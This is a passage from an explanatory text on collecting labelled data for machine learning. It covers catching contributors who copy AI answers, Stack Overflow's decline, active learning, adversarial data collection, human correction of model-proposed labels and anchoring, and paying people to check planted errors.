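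Suppose 80% of the photographs that the model labels "topi" do show a topi. Two honest volunteers who are each right 90% of the time agree on the same photograph 82% of the time. On two different photographs from this group, their answers match 61.5% of the time because both say "topi" so often. Their score is the difference, 0.205. Someone who copies the model always says "topi", and so matches an honest volunteer 74% of the time whether or not the photograph is the same, which gives a score of zero. Two copiers match 100% of the time in both cases, so they also score zero.

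The calculation assumes that the questions are similar and the contributors interchangeable. To guard against every way of cheating, it also needs the team's AI answers to account for all the agreement between copiers, and between copiers and the truth. Zhang, Pang and colleagues tested this condition with five models and found that it generally failed, because two runs of the same model still had something in common after accounting for a third run. But when the team used the same model as the cheaters, people agreed with each other, beyond what the AI explained, more than copiers agreed with people or with other copiers. This weaker condition is enough to catch "naive" cheating, in which a contributor answers some questions honestly and copies or guesses the rest.

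They then replaced some of the people in real datasets with simulated cheaters and measured how reliably each method scored honest people above the cheaters, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the task was choosing the better of two AI responses, the new method reached 0.85 and the best alternative 0.70. When the task was marking comments as hateful, offensive or toxic, the new method was ahead by only 0.01 or 0.02. Dawid and Skene's method often did better when the cheaters were guessing, and it copes well when copiers are few or use different models.

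The method can miss people who form their own opinion and then blend it with the AI's, and people who use a different model from the team's. It also rewards honest contributors for sharing a mistake that the AI doesn't make. If the AI is always right, the method can't tell honest contributors from copiers. Every photograph in the "topi" group would then show a topi, so the two honest volunteers would match 82% of the time on the same photograph and on different ones, and they would score zero like the copiers.

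### When AI help improves the labels

In that last case, copying would not harm the labels, and some researchers argue that AI help is often welcome when the question is factual. The 2023 experiment on Prolific supports this view. Summaries that the classifier marked as AI-written kept 40% of the abstracts' essential keywords, compared with 31% for the human ones, and telling people not to use AI reduced the share of keywords kept even in the human summaries. Of 120 researchers who answered Velutharambath and colleagues' question about acceptable use, 61 accepted AI help in some circumstances, most often for polishing language, and 14 rejected it entirely.

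But contributors who use AI aren't necessarily careful. Only 67% of the contributors Xu and Malkin suspected of using AI passed a multiple-choice comprehension check, compared with 91% of the others, although the chatbots answered it correctly. The suspected contributors may have used AI for the writing and clicked through the rest. A team that wants a model's labels can also run the model itself, probably for less money, and then it knows which labels came from the model. Openly showing every contributor an AI suggestion is useful mainly for the same reason, because the team knows where AI was involved. AI answers don't help when the team is asking what a person thinks, as with a rating or a moral judgement.

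### Contributors who stop contributing

Other people have stopped contributing and ask a chatbot instead. The best-measured case is Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer each other's questions without pay and vote on the answers. Its archive has been an important source of training data for language models. *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms* (Del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs, 2024) compared it with four similar sites that ChatGPT should have affected less: a Russian and a Chinese site, because ChatGPT was officially unavailable in those countries, and two mathematics sites, because ChatGPT was then bad at mathematics. Over the six months after ChatGPT's release, Stack Overflow had on average 15% fewer posts than the other sites' trend implied, and about 25% fewer by the end. The true effect was probably larger, since some users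 of the other sites had access to ChatGPT too.

PPC Land's *Stack Overflow drops to 1,442 questions in July* (2026) reports that new questions on Stack Overflow fell from 1,336,266 in 2022 to 108,981 in 2025, and that the July 2026 total was 0.7% of that in the peak month, March 2014. These counts exclude deleted questions.

ChatGPT can't be the whole explanation for Stack Overflow's decline, which began around 2014, as The Pragmatic Engineer's *Stack overflow is almost dead* points out. Many users blame unfriendly moderation. PPC Land cites a sample of 968 posts by newcomers in which 49% were closed, ignored or marked down without explanation. Moderation could account for a slow decline, but hardly for the sudden change at the end of 2022. Weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year, and then fell by 20,000 in six months. It is harder to say how much of the later collapse is due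 to AI, because capable models soon reached Russia and China and improved at mathematics, so del Rio-Chanona and colleagues no longer had unaffected sites to compare with.

Easy questions declined fastest. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *The Uneven Decline of Collective Knowledge Production*, used an AI classifier to grade 54,600 questions about Python. Basic questions fell from about 33% of the total before ChatGPT to 7% three years later, while advanced ones rose from 15% to 54%. They conclude from these shares that harder knowledge "persists", but the total was shrinking. If Python is typical, the number of advanced questions the site received fell from about 17,000 a month in 2022 to fewer than 2,000 in December 2025.

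The people who answer have also changed. *Navigating the Changing Landscape of Online Knowledge Consumption and Production* (Kim, Vitale and colleagues, 2026) followed users for a year before and a year after ChatGPT's release. Users who had mainly answered questions posted fewer answers, while those who had mainly asked them began to answer more. The second group's answers became increasingly similar in wording to GPT-3.5's answers to the same questions, and askers accepted a smaller share of them than before. Stack Overflow had banned AI-written posts within a week of the release.

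Programmers still produce data when they ask a chatbot questions, but del Rio-Chanona and colleagues point out that the data belongs to the company that runs the chatbot. Answers written by a model are a doubtful substitute for the lost human ones, since training on them can make later models worse. Other programmers don't see a private conversation, so they can't vote on the answer or correct it.

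## Choosing or writing examples that the model finds hard

Human answers cost money, and on sites like Stack Overflow they are becoming scarce, so a team has good reason to use them where they will improve the model most. One more photograph of a zebra in clear daylight would barely improve the reserve's model. In *active learning*, the model's output determines which items people label next. In *adversarial data collection*, people try to write new examples that the current model gets wrong.

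### Letting the model choose

In *uncertainty sampling*, the simplest form of active learning, the reserve's volunteers would label the photographs that the model is least sure about. In each round, the model gives every unlabelled item a probability for each possible label, and a formula turns these probabilities into a single uncertainty score. Contributors label the highest-scoring items, and the team then retrains the model.

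Lowell, Lipton and Wallace (2018), in *Practical Obstacles to Deploying Active Learning*, call entropy perhaps the most widely used score. For an item x with possible labels y₁, y₂ and so on, it is

H(x) = −Σⱼ P(yⱼ | x) × log P(yⱼ | x)

where P(yⱼ | x) is the probability that the model gives to label yⱼ. Entropy is zero when one label has all the probability, and highest when every label has the same share. With logarithms to base 2, the unit is the bit. Here are three photographs from the reserve:

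| Photograph | Thomson's gazelle | Topi | Hartebeest | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 98% | 1% | 1% | 0.16 bits |
| B | 0% | 50% | 50% | 1.00 bits |
| C | 20% | 60% | 20% | 1.37 bits |

For photograph C, the sum is 0.6 × 0.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 + 0.2 × 2.32 = 1.37. Volunteers would therefore label C first, then B, and probably never get to A. A simpler rule, which picks the item whose top label has the lowest probability, would put B ahead of C. Other methods train several models and pick the items on which the models disagree, or pick items unlike any that people have already labelled.

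### Biased samples and confident mistakes

Uncertainty sampling produces a labelled set that doesn't resemble the collection it came from. Topi and hartebeest might appear in 4% of the reserve's photographs but in half of those the model selects. A simple model that can't fit every case will then fit the unusual ones better and the typical ones worse. The selected photographs are also harder than average, so the model's error rate on them will be higher than on the whole collection. Measuring accuracy therefore requires a separate random sample.

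Uncertainty sampling finds mistakes the model makes with low confidence, but confident mistakes are harder to fix because it doesn't select them for review. Photograph A, for example, might really show a Grant's gazelle. Volunteers who have learned about the rump patch would correct the label if they saw the picture, but its entropy is only 0.16 bits, so every antelope picture the model is less sure about comes before it in the queue.

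Farquhar, Gal and Rainforth (2021), in *On Statistical Bias In Active Learning*, give a remedy for the bias. The team picks items at random, with higher probabilities for the more useful ones, and records the probability of each pick. It then multiplies the model's error on each item by a weight:

vₘ = 1 + (N − M)/(N − m) × (1/((N − m + 1) × qₘ) − 1)

N is the size of the pool, M is the number of items that people label, m is the item's place in the picking order, and qₘ is the probability that the procedure would pick it at that point. If all the remaining items are equally likely to be picked at each step, every weight is 1. In a pool of 1,000 items from which people label 100, a first pick that was ten times as likely as under an equal draw has a weight of 0.19, and one that was half as likely has a weight of 1.90. Averaged over many repetitions, the weighted error equals the error the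 team would have measured by labelling the whole pool.

That guarantee holds only if every item has some chance of being picked. If Grant's gazelles make up 5% of the pool, the model gets them all wrong, and the procedure never picks one, the weighted error rate will be five percentage points too low. Farquhar and colleagues suggest meeting this requirement by picking any remaining item at random with a small probability, and otherwise taking the one with the highest score.

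The random picks can turn up confident mistakes, but the weights waste most of the other labels. Say the reserve's volunteers label 10,000 photographs out of 990,000, and one pick in ten is random. About 50 of the 1,000 random photographs would show a Grant's gazelle, which is enough for someone to notice the problem. But each random photograph gets a weight of about 10, and the 9,000 that the model selected share less than 1% of the total weight, so the estimate rests almost entirely on 1,000 labels. Selection probabilities that rise gradually with the model's uncertainty would spread the weight more evenly.

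The weights don't always improve the trained model either. Farquhar and colleagues found that they helped when fitting a straight line to data, but made neural networks that classified handwritten digits slightly less accurate. A neural network tends to fit its training examples too closely, which makes its error on them misleadingly low. Selecting hard examples raises that error, so the two distortions partly cancel, and correcting only one can make the model worse. They advise using the weights when testing a model, where they do little harm, and being more cautious about using them to train one that can over-fit.

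### Does it beat a random choice?

Researchers usually test active learning on a labelled dataset. They hide the labels, reveal those for the items the model selects, and compare the result with that of a random selection of the same size. Lowell and colleagues did this with three kinds of text classifier and four datasets. Active learning beat random selection in 60.9% of the comparisons. At least one selection method did better than random in 75% of the combinations of model, dataset and training-set size, but a real team has to choose its method in advance. Finding out which one works would require labelling a large random sample, which active learning was meant to avoid.

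Teams also tend to keep labels after replacing the model that selected the examples, and those examples may not help the next model. When Lowell and colleagues trained one model on examples selected by another, it did better than with random examples in only 37.5% of cases. In distinguishing subjective sentences from objective ones, a recurrent network reached 87.6% accuracy with examples it had selected itself, 86.7% with random ones, and 85.8% with examples selected by a convolutional network. Results were better for finding names of people and places in text, where selected examples mostly helped even after a change of model, though by less than two points. These were small models that predate the current generation, but the problem applies to any dataset that a team expects to reuse.

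In *Mind Your Outliers!*, Karamcheti, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested eight selection methods on questions about pictures, using five models and four datasets. None of the methods reliably beat random selection. To find out why, they trained a model on the whole pool and tracked how much probability it gave to each correct answer during training. For 25–30% of the examples, that probability started low and stayed there. Some of these questions required reading words in the picture, some required outside knowledge, such as what a symbol on a car's bonnet stands for, and some had several good answers. The selection methods picked such questions early and in large numbers, and the models learned little from them.

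When Karamcheti and colleagues removed half the pool, mostly these outliers, active learning became up to two or three times as efficient as random selection. The result supports their diagnosis, but removing outliers this way isn't a practical remedy because they needed the answers for the whole pool to find them.

The reserve has the same problem with a picture that shows only a blurred tail. The model spreads its probability over many species, so the entropy is high, but the volunteers can't identify the animal either. Entropy doesn't distinguish a photograph the model could learn from from one that lacks the necessary information. Such photographs can still help improve the instructions. The questionnaire for *Reassessing Active Learning Adoption in Contemporary NLP* (2025) includes the wish to test guidelines on difficult examples as a possible motive for active learning, alongside lower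 cost.

### Active learning with language models

Language models can now label a whole collection cheaply, so some teams use active learning to decide which of those labels people should check. *DALL* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which users and a language model write simple rules that give every text a provisional label. The system then selects texts for which its confidence is low and the rules disagree. The language model analyses these texts and helps the user to correct the labels or improve the rules. Including disagreement between rules is useful because it can expose a mistake that the confidence score alone would miss.

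In a comparison with two existing labelling tools and with labels from GPT-3.5 Turbo, the system was at least as accurate and took substantially less time. GPT-3.5 Turbo is several generations old, so the comparison doesn't show how much human checking a current model's labels would need. Li and colleagues also cite experiments in which small models trained by active learning outperformed GPT-3.5 after experts had labelled only a little data, though a stronger language model would be harder to outperform.

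Entropy can also be used to select which of a program's actions people should judge. Erskine and colleagues requested feedback only on the actions whose merit was most uncertain, in simple games and in a simulation of blood glucose control in diabetes. The programs learned faster in most of the tasks, especially where an action always had the same result. The feedback was simulated, so the experiments leave out the likely difficulty that real contributors may also be less reliable on the hardest cases.

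### Writing examples that fool the model

Active learning can select only from items the team already has. In adversarial collection, contributors can try any input and see at once whether the model gets it wrong, so they can find mistakes that the model makes with high confidence.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) asked contributors on Mechanical Turk to write sentences that a model would label wrongly. The model had to decide whether a sentence follows from a passage, contradicts it, or does neither. Each contributor was given a passage and one of these three labels, and wrote a sentence to match. They saw the model's probabilities and kept trying until it predicted the wrong label or they reached the limit of five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds. For a passage about a crowd chanting the name of a goose that had run onto a rugby pitch, one contributor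 wrote that the crowd believed they knew the goose's name. That follows from the passage, but the model predicted "neither".

A contributor can also "fool" a model by giving a sentence the wrong label. Two other people therefore checked each apparent success, with a third to break ties, and writers earned a bonus only for examples that passed. After each round, the researchers trained new models on the results and made those the next target:

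| Round | Models to fool | Passages | Training examples | Confirmed model errors | Average tries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | BERT | Wikipedia | 16,946 | 18.3% | 3.4 |
| 2 | Several versions of RoBERTa | Wikipedia | 45,460 | 8.1% | 6.4 |
| 3 | Several stronger versions of RoBERTa | Wikipedia, news, fiction, speech and others | 100,459 | 8.6% | 6.4 |

BERT and RoBERTa are language models from 2018 and 2019 and are very small by today's standards. Errors rose slightly in round 3 because of the new kinds of passage. On Wikipedia passages alone, the error rate fell to 6.9%. The training sets also include sentences that failed to fool the model, but the test sets contain only sentences confirmed to have fooled it.

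Nie and colleagues replaced part of an ordinary training set with adversarial data, keeping the total the same, to separate the effect of hard examples from the effect of having more examples. RoBERTa's accuracy on adversarial examples rose from 48% to 73% for the first round, from 25% to 42% for the second, and from 31% to 41% for the third. Its accuracy on two ordinary datasets barely changed, rising from 93.2% to 93.3% on one and staying at 90.8% on the other.

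A test made from one model's mistakes is a poor way to compare that model with others. XLNet, another model of the period, trained on the same data as RoBERTa and did worse on the ordinary tests and on round 1, where contributors had tried to fool BERT. But it beat RoBERTa on rounds 2 and 3, where contributors had tried to fool RoBERTa.

*Dynabench* (2021) turned this procedure into a general platform where contributors use a web browser to write examples meant to fool a live model. The software made controlled comparisons easier, and two research teams built on it to test whether adversarial examples are better training data than ordinary ones.

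### One round and twenty rounds

*On the Efficacy of Adversarial Data Collection for Question Answering* (Kaushik, Kiela and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised experiment in which 741 people wrote questions about short Wikipedia passages and highlighted the answers. One group tried to fool a BERT model, another tried to fool an ELECTRA model, and the third wrote questions with no model present. Everyone earned $0.75 for five questions, and the first two groups earned another $0.15 for each question that fooled the model. The experiment had only one round, so the target models never changed.

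Training on questions that had fooled a model helped with other adversarial questions. RoBERTa answered 21.9% of one such test exactly right, compared with 12.8% after training on the same number of ordinary questions. But on twelve datasets from other sources, training on ordinary questions usually worked better. For BERT, it was significantly better on nine of them, and by more than ten points on six. On SQuAD, a widely used set of questions about Wikipedia, BERT answered 42.6% exactly right after training on questions that had fooled it, 51.9% after training on a random selection of the questions people wrote while trying to fool it, and 56.4% after training on ordinary questions.

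The contributors' incentives explain at least part of this. BERT was probably good at questions about dates and people, so those questions rarely earned a bonus. In one sample of ordinary questions, 148 began with "when", compared with 50 in a sample of fooling questions of the same size. Active learning has the same sampling bias, except that here the contributors produced it. Kaushik and colleagues suggest giving people existing questions to edit, which would keep the mix of questions closer to normal.

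Wallace, Williams and colleagues (2021), in *Analyzing Dynamic Adversarial Training Data in the Limit*, suspected that one round was too few. They returned to the task of judging, yes or no, whether a sentence follows from a passage, and ran twenty rounds on ten passages. One group wrote sentences with no model present, another tried to fool a fixed model, and a third tried to fool a model that the researchers updated after every round. Each group wrote 11,000 sentences, of which about 7,000 passed checking. For the test, experts wrote about 1,000 new sentences on the same passages without a model.

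For the first four rounds, ordinary sentences gave the best results. They then stopped helping much, while the adversarial ones kept improving the model. After twenty rounds, the model trained with the updated target was right 84.4% of the time. It made 26% fewer errors than the model trained on ordinary sentences, which puts the latter at about 79%. People scored 93.2%. Adversarial sentences cost about twice as much each, but Wallace and colleagues judged them better value in the long run. They also worked better for ALBERT, a model not used in the collection, which reached 85.8% with adversarial sentences and 83.1% with ordinary ones.

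The number of rounds only partly explains why the two studies point in different directions. In the twenty-round study, even the group with an unchanging target produced better training data than the group with no model. The unchanging-target group had about 710 usable sentences per passage, whereas Kaushik and colleagues' BERT training set had about three questions per passage. Hundreds of examples leave room for the obvious points as well as the difficult ones, but when there are only three, each awkward question replaces an ordinary one.

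The studies also used different tests. Kaushik and colleagues got their most negative results on unfamiliar datasets, while Wallace and colleagues found gains on the ten passages that their model had trained on. When Wallace and colleagues tried two outside datasets, all three training methods gave about the same accuracy, and none was clearly better than the starting model. So neither study found that adversarial data generally improves performance on unfamiliar material. It lowered accuracy in the first study and made no difference in the second, perhaps because Wallace and colleagues were adding to a model that had already learned from several large ordinary datasets. Kaushik and colleagues' results fit that explanation, since adding adversarial questions to an existing training set hurt accuracy less than training on them alone.

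### When hard examples carry over

Hard examples do help with unfamiliar material when it contains the same kind of difficulty. Nie and colleagues tried their models on "stress tests" that each isolate one problem. Adding the adversarial data raised RoBERTa's accuracy on numerical reasoning from 62.1% to 80.6%, but its accuracy on sentences with distracting negations stayed at about 62%. Contributors had used numbers to fool the models in 38% of the round 1 examples that an expert analysed and 32% of those from round 2. Similarly, the main exception to Kaushik and colleagues' negative results was DROP, an adversarial dataset that requires numerical reasoning. RoBERTa scored 34.1% on DROP after training on questions that had fooled BERT, and 24.4% after training on ordinary ones.

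For ordinary cases, the evidence favours adding hard examples to a broad random sample rather than replacing it with them. The hard examples need correct labels, the model must be able to learn from them, and there must be enough of them to keep common cases well covered. A team with a small budget may do better with random examples, as in the first four rounds of Wallace and colleagues' study.

To prepare a model for unfamiliar cases, the team has to know something about the inputs it will receive. The forest reserve that borrowed the wildlife model needed pictures of leopards at night. More labels for distant antelopes in daylight would not have helped there, however uncertain the model was about them. No selection rule could have picked out leopard pictures from a collection that had none.

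## People correcting labels proposed by the model

Choosing examples well reduces the number of labels people have to supply, and having the model propose labels reduces the work on each one. A volunteer who sees "topi" already filled in only has to confirm or change it. How much time this saves depends on the task. Tracing a zebra's outline takes much longer than judging whether a finished outline fits, but someone deciding what a paragraph is about has to read it either way. Proposals can also change people's answers through *anchoring*, the tendency of a person's judgement to shift towards a suggestion already on the screen.

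### Segment Anything

Meta's Segment Anything projects are the most fully documented example of training a model on people's corrections to its own proposals. Segmentation means marking exactly which pixels of a picture belong to an object, and the marked area is called a mask. The first project, which Kirillov and colleagues described in 2023, had three stages. In the first, people clicked on an object, the model proposed a mask, and they corrected it with more clicks or a digital brush and eraser. As the team retrained the model on the results, the average time per mask fell from 34 seconds to 14. In the second stage, the model filled in the masks it was confident about and people added the objects it had missed. These objects were harder to mark, and the average time rose back to 34 seconds. In the last stage, the model worked alone and produced 1.1 billion masks for 11 million pictures.

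To check the automatic masks, the team drew 500 pictures at random and asked professionals to improve every mask in them. In 94% of cases, the original and improved masks overlapped by more than 90% (the area they shared divided by the total area they covered together). But the professionals started from the model's masks, so they could have left a slightly wrong edge in place if it looked plausible. Tests on 23 datasets labelled by other teams avoid this problem. Given a single click on an object, the model outlined it better than a strong earlier tool on 16 of the 23 datasets.

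The 2023 model outlined one object at a time. SAM 3, released in November 2025, takes a short phrase such as "striped cat" and outlines every matching object in a picture or video. Carion, Gustafson and colleagues (2025) describe in *SAM 3* how they produced the model's training data. One AI model proposes phrases for a picture, and another proposes masks for each phrase. A first check accepts or rejects the masks. A second check determines whether they cover every matching object, and if they don't, a person adds, removes or edits masks. The second check is necessary because the proposed masks can all be accurate even when the model has missed an object, such as a sixth zebra partly hidden by a bush.

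The work had four phases:

| Phase | Material | Who made the two checks | Training | Data added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Randomly chosen pictures | People | First version of SAM 3 | 4.3 million picture–phrase pairs |
| 2 | Pictures, with some phrases chosen to mislead SAM 3 | AI verifiers and people | SAM 3 retrained six times | 122 million pairs |
| 3 | Harder pictures from 15 datasets, and rarer phrases | AI verifiers, with some human labels for new kinds of picture | SAM 3 retrained seven times, the verifiers three times | 19.5 million pairs |
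| 4 | Videos | AI verifiers and people, with people concentrating on likely failures | SAM 3 extended to video | 52,500 videos |

The AI verifiers were versions of Llama 3.2, a language model, that the team had trained on people's accept and reject decisions from phase 1. Using them instead of human checkers roughly doubled the rate of labelling. People still edited the masks when a set was incomplete, and could throw out phrases that were too ambiguous to label. When the team moved to a new kind of picture, the verifier that judged single masks worked without further training, but the one that looked for missing objects needed new human labels. In video, people concentrated on crowded scenes and on clips where the model had lost track of an object.

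Carion and colleagues describe the verifiers' accuracy as near-human in one place and as equal to or better than people's in another. But the verifiers learned from the decisions of people who could see the proposed mask. If those people tended to miss a certain kind of plausible mistake, the verifiers probably learned to miss it too, and comparing them with people's decisions would not reveal it. SAM 3 still improved on earlier models. On LVIS, a dataset labelled by other researchers, it scored 48.8 out of 100 for finding and outlining objects without having trained on it, compared with a previous best of 38.5.

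### One expert and a medieval Latin parser

In *Correction as Annotation*, Pizzorno (2026) worked alone on a much smaller loop to train a parser, a program that identifies each word's part of speech and the word it depends on grammatically. The texts were 160 inventories of goods from Marseille, written between 1258 and 1446 in Latin mixed with Occitan, the local vernacular. Existing Latin parsers did badly on these lists, which seldom contain a verb and are full of names for household objects. In each of nine rounds, the current parser labelled about 200 randomly chosen sentences, then Pizzorno corrected the labels and trained a new parser on all the corrections so far.

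| Round | Words whose grammatical link Pizzorno changed | Minutes per sentence | New parser: part of speech right | New parser: grammatical link right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 80% | 48% |
| 1 | 54% | 2.57 | 74% | 64% |
| 3 | 23% | 1.28 | 75% | 65% |
| 5 | 14% | 0.85 | 83% | 72% |
| 7 | 16% | 0.75 | 92% | 82% |
| 9 | 18% | 0.50 | 98% | 92% |

The corrections took 33 hours. The final parser was far better at reading inventories than the starting one, which had trained on about 31 times as much text, mostly by Thomas Aquinas. But accuracy on prepositions fell from 98% to 4% after two rounds and did not recover until the sixth. Pizzorno attributes this to the small and unbalanced training set. The two largest jumps in accuracy also coincided with new versions of the parser's numerical descriptions of words, so the corrections may not account for all of the improvement.

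Pizzorno recommends measuring progress by the share of words changed, because this needs no separate test set. The share falls when the parser improves, but it would also fall if the corrector let more mistakes through. After round 5 the share stopped falling, yet the time per sentence dropped by another 41%. Either practice or less careful reading could explain that drop.

Neither the test set nor a consistency check settles the matter. Pizzorno made the test set's grammatical links by correcting a parser's output too. In different rounds, Pizzorno gave the same words the same part of speech in 99.3% of cases, but the later parsers had learned from the earlier corrections and would often have proposed the same answer again.

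### How proposals change people's answers

Measuring anchoring requires answers to the same items from people who have seen the proposals and people who haven't. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara made this comparison in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), with 410 contributors who supplied more than 7,000 sets of labels. In the main experiment, contributors marked which of 20 themes, such as mistrust of vaccines, appeared in each of 200 quotations from conversations in New York about Covid-19. Five people labelled each quotation, and a theme counted if at least three chose it. Some contributors saw no suggestions, while others saw themes suggested by GPT-4 or Llama 3.1, either as a line of text or already highlighted on the form.

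Contributors took 54 seconds per quotation without GPT-4's suggestions and between 66 and 91 seconds with them, though part of the increase may come from an extra question about how helpful the suggestions were. The overlap between the group's labels and GPT-4's was 40% without suggestions and 81–87% with them, depending on how they were displayed. Telling people that the suggestions came from AI did not prevent this rise in overlap. The number of quotations given the theme "basing decisions on data" went from 4 to 19, so a health department using the labels would have got a different picture of why people chose to be vaccinated.

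The models' measured performance also rose. Schroeder and colleagues used the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only when a model finds most of the themes that apply and adds few that don't. GPT-4 scored 0.47 and Llama 0.44 against labels from people who had seen no suggestions. The same answers scored 0.79 for each model against labels from people who had seen that model's suggestions.

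The experiment doesn't show that the new labels were worse. The themes are partly a matter of interpretation, people who worked alone often disagreed, and a suggestion may have helped a tired reader notice something they had missed. Contributors who saw suggestions did about as well on simple comprehension checks as those who didn't. But a score of 0.79 can't be evidence that GPT-4 labels these conversations as people do, because its suggestions influenced the answers it was scored against.

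In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) asked 2,784 people to check greenhouse gas emissions figures against tables from company reports. The researchers knew the correct answers and had prepared every figure themselves, but presented each one as an AI's suggestion. Each person saw ten tables. Only the last seven counted towards the results, and four of those came with a wrong suggestion.

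Half the participants had to type in the right figure whenever they rejected a suggestion. This extra work made them accept more of the wrong suggestions, but also reject fewer of the right ones. Overall accuracy was therefore similar, at 68% with the extra work and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when Beck and colleagues allowed for participants' characteristics. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors and were more accurate overall, even though they rejected more correct figures. This finding is a correlation, and it covers only the 1,230 participants who had answered the questions about attitudes. Seeing three wrong suggestions at the start did not make people more careful afterwards.

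The kind of mistake mattered most. Participants caught 82% of errors such as swapped digits and about 77% of figures taken from the wrong year or category, but only 31% of errors that required understanding the rules for which emissions count. A majority vote would widen this gap. If five people check each figure independently, a majority will reject a swapped digit 96% of the time but an error involving those rules only 18% of the time.

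Experts are also susceptible to a model's suggestions. For *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues asked 28 pathology specialists to estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. Two weeks later, the specialists repeated the task with an AI's estimates on the screen. In their new answers, they gave the AI's estimate a weight of 0.44 and their own earlier estimate a weight of 0.55. When they had only ten seconds per image, the weight they gave the AI's estimate rose to 0.48. More experienced specialists relied on it less.

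With the AI's help, the specialists' typical error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points without time pressure, and from 15.3 to 12.2 with it. But an estimate on the wrong side of 25%, the minimum for a common genetic test, can lead to a misleading result. In 67 of the 560 aided estimates, a specialist switched to the AI's side of 25%. These changes corrected 29 mistakes and created 38. Nobody repeated the task without the AI, so some of the changes may be ordinary variation between two estimates made a fortnight apart.

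*More Than Sum of Its Parts* (Sun, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports almost no anchoring. To build a collection of hateful and harmless posts that combine a picture with text, the team showed contributors an AI's verdict on the picture alone and on the text alone, then asked them to judge the combination. To test whether these hints biased the labels, the team had the same contributors label 500 new posts without them. Agreement between contributors, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.57 without hints and 0.59 with them. After the team filtered out posts on which people disagreed, it was 0.94 in both cases.

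Agreement between contributors is the wrong measure for that conclusion, because hints can move people's answers towards the AI's without changing how often people agree with each other. The result is still weak evidence against a strong influence, since showing everyone the same hint would normally make their answers more alike, as it did in Schroeder and colleagues' experiment. The hints also didn't answer the final question, which may make them less influential than a finished answer. A direct test would have checked whether labels for the same posts were closer to the AI's own verdicts with hints than without them.

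### The arithmetic of corrected proposals

Suppose the reserve's model proposes a species for each of 1,000 photographs and gets 900 right. The volunteers correct 60% of the wrong proposals, leave the other 40% unchanged, and change 1% of the right ones to wrong ones.

- Of the 900 right proposals, they keep 891 and spoil 9.
- Of the 100 wrong proposals, they fix 60 and keep 40.

The finished labels are right on 891 + 60 = 951 photographs, or 95.1%. The model's proposals match these labels on 891 + 40 = 931 photographs, so its measured accuracy is 93.1%, although its true accuracy is 90%. The 40 mistakes nobody noticed count as correct, and they also go into the next round's training data, which trains the model to repeat them.

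In general, let a be the share of proposals that are right, f the share of wrong ones that people fix, and s the share of right ones that they spoil. Then

accuracy of the labels = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)f

measured accuracy of the model = a(1 − s) + (1 − a)(1 − f)

The second quantity is simply the share of proposals that nobody changed. If the volunteers accepted everything without looking, the model would score 100%. With the same fixing and spoiling rates as before, the results for better and worse models are:

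| Proposals that are right | Labels right after correction | Model's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 83.4% | 75.4% |
| 80% | 91.2% | 87.2% |
| 90% | 95.1% | 93.1% |
| 95% | 97.1% | 96.1% |
| 99% | 98.6% | 98.4% |

In the last row, the volunteers make the labels worse because they fix 6 of the model's 10 mistakes in 1,000 photographs but spoil about 10 correct labels. At these rates, volunteers spoil more labels than they fix once the model is right more than 98.4% of the time. A team can raise that threshold by getting a second opinion before it accepts a change, but this may also block some good corrections.

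The rates of 60% and 1% are assumptions, and real rates vary. Beck and colleagues' participants caught 31% to 82% of errors, depending on the type, and on one confusing table only 21% accepted a correct figure. More than half the suggestions that counted in that experiment were wrong, so it is weak evidence of how alert people remain when a model is nearly always right.

### Blind labels and planted errors

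The most reliable remedy is to hide the model's proposals for some of the photographs. A *trusted sample* is a small random sample of the cases the model is used on, which people label carefully without seeing the model's answers. With 500 such photographs, a team would measure a true accuracy of 90% to within about 2.6 percentage points with 95% confidence, which is just precise enough to distinguish it from the misleading 93.1%. If other volunteers label the same photographs with the proposals showing, the team can also measure how much the proposals change people's answers.

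Blind labels, which people produce without seeing the model's answer, take more work because people have to create each one from scratch and several may need to check it. They can also be wrong, because the people labelling may not know how to recognise a species such as Grant's gazelle.

A second remedy is to plant errors. The team shows some deliberately wrong proposals, for photographs whose species it already knows, and counts how many the volunteers fix. It can measure the spoiling rate in the same way, with proposals it knows to be right. These two rates are enough to estimate the model's true accuracy from the share of proposals that people change, c:

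a = (f − c) / (f − s)

In the example, the volunteers change 69 proposals in 1,000, which gives (0.60 − 0.069) / (0.60 − 0.01) = 0.90, the correct answer.

The estimate depends on how closely the planted errors resemble the model's real ones. If the team plants obvious mistakes and people catch 82% of them, the formula gives 92.7%. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (Yin, Su and Li, 2026) suggests reusing mistakes that the model really made and that people later corrected. These are more realistic than invented ones, but they don't include the mistakes that everyone missed, so the catch rate will probably still look too high. Adding mistakes from a blind sample would help, since finding them doesn't depend on someone having rejected a proposal.

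Schroeder and colleagues suggest showing the model's confidence, or several possible labels instead of one. This might reduce the influence of the proposals on people's choices, but the researchers did not test it.

### Paying people to check a model that is usually right

A contributor who accepts every proposal from a 99% accurate model will submit labels that are 99% accurate. Yin and colleagues prove that paying for accuracy can't solve this problem at a reasonable price. Suppose a contributor values the effort of checking a proposal at 2 cents, and checking has a 60% chance of catching a mistake if there is one. If the team pays R for each correct label and the model is wrong with probability p, checking raises the contributor's expected pay by 0.6 × p × R. To make checking worthwhile, R must be at least 33 cents when the model is wrong 10% of the time, and at least $3.33 when it is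 wrong 1% of the time.

With a flat rate like this, the necessary payment grows in proportion to 1/p. Yin and colleagues show that more elaborate rules, such as a large prize for a nearly perfect record, can at best slow this growth. The payment still rises without limit as the model's error rate approaches zero under any rule based only on accuracy, including random spot checks and payment for agreeing with other contributors.

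Their solution is to plant errors and pay a bonus for each one that a contributor fixes. If 5% of the proposals are planted errors, a contributor earns an expected 0.05 × 0.6 × b for checking a proposal, where b is the bonus. A bonus of 67 cents is then enough, and it costs the team an average of 2 cents per proposal, however accurate the model becomes. Contributors know how common the planted errors are but not which proposals contain them, so they have to check them all. The team removes the planted items from the data or replaces their labels with the known answers.

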